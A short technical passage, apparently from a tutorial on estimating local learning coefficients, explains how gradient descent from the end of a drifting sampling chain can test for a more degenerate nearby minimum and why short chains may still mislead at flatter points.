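A more direct test is to run gradient descent from the point where a drifting chain ended. The user can check that the minimum it reaches has the same loss as w*, then start new short chains at both points. A lower estimate at the new minimum supports the explanation that a more degenerate neighbour caused the fall. This result could still be misleading. For example, the chain may only have moved from (0,1) to (0,0.3), where λ is also 1/2 but the loss is less steep. A chain at (0,0.3) takes over a hundred times as long to settle as one at (0,1), so a short chain could give a lower estimate there even though the coefficient is the same.
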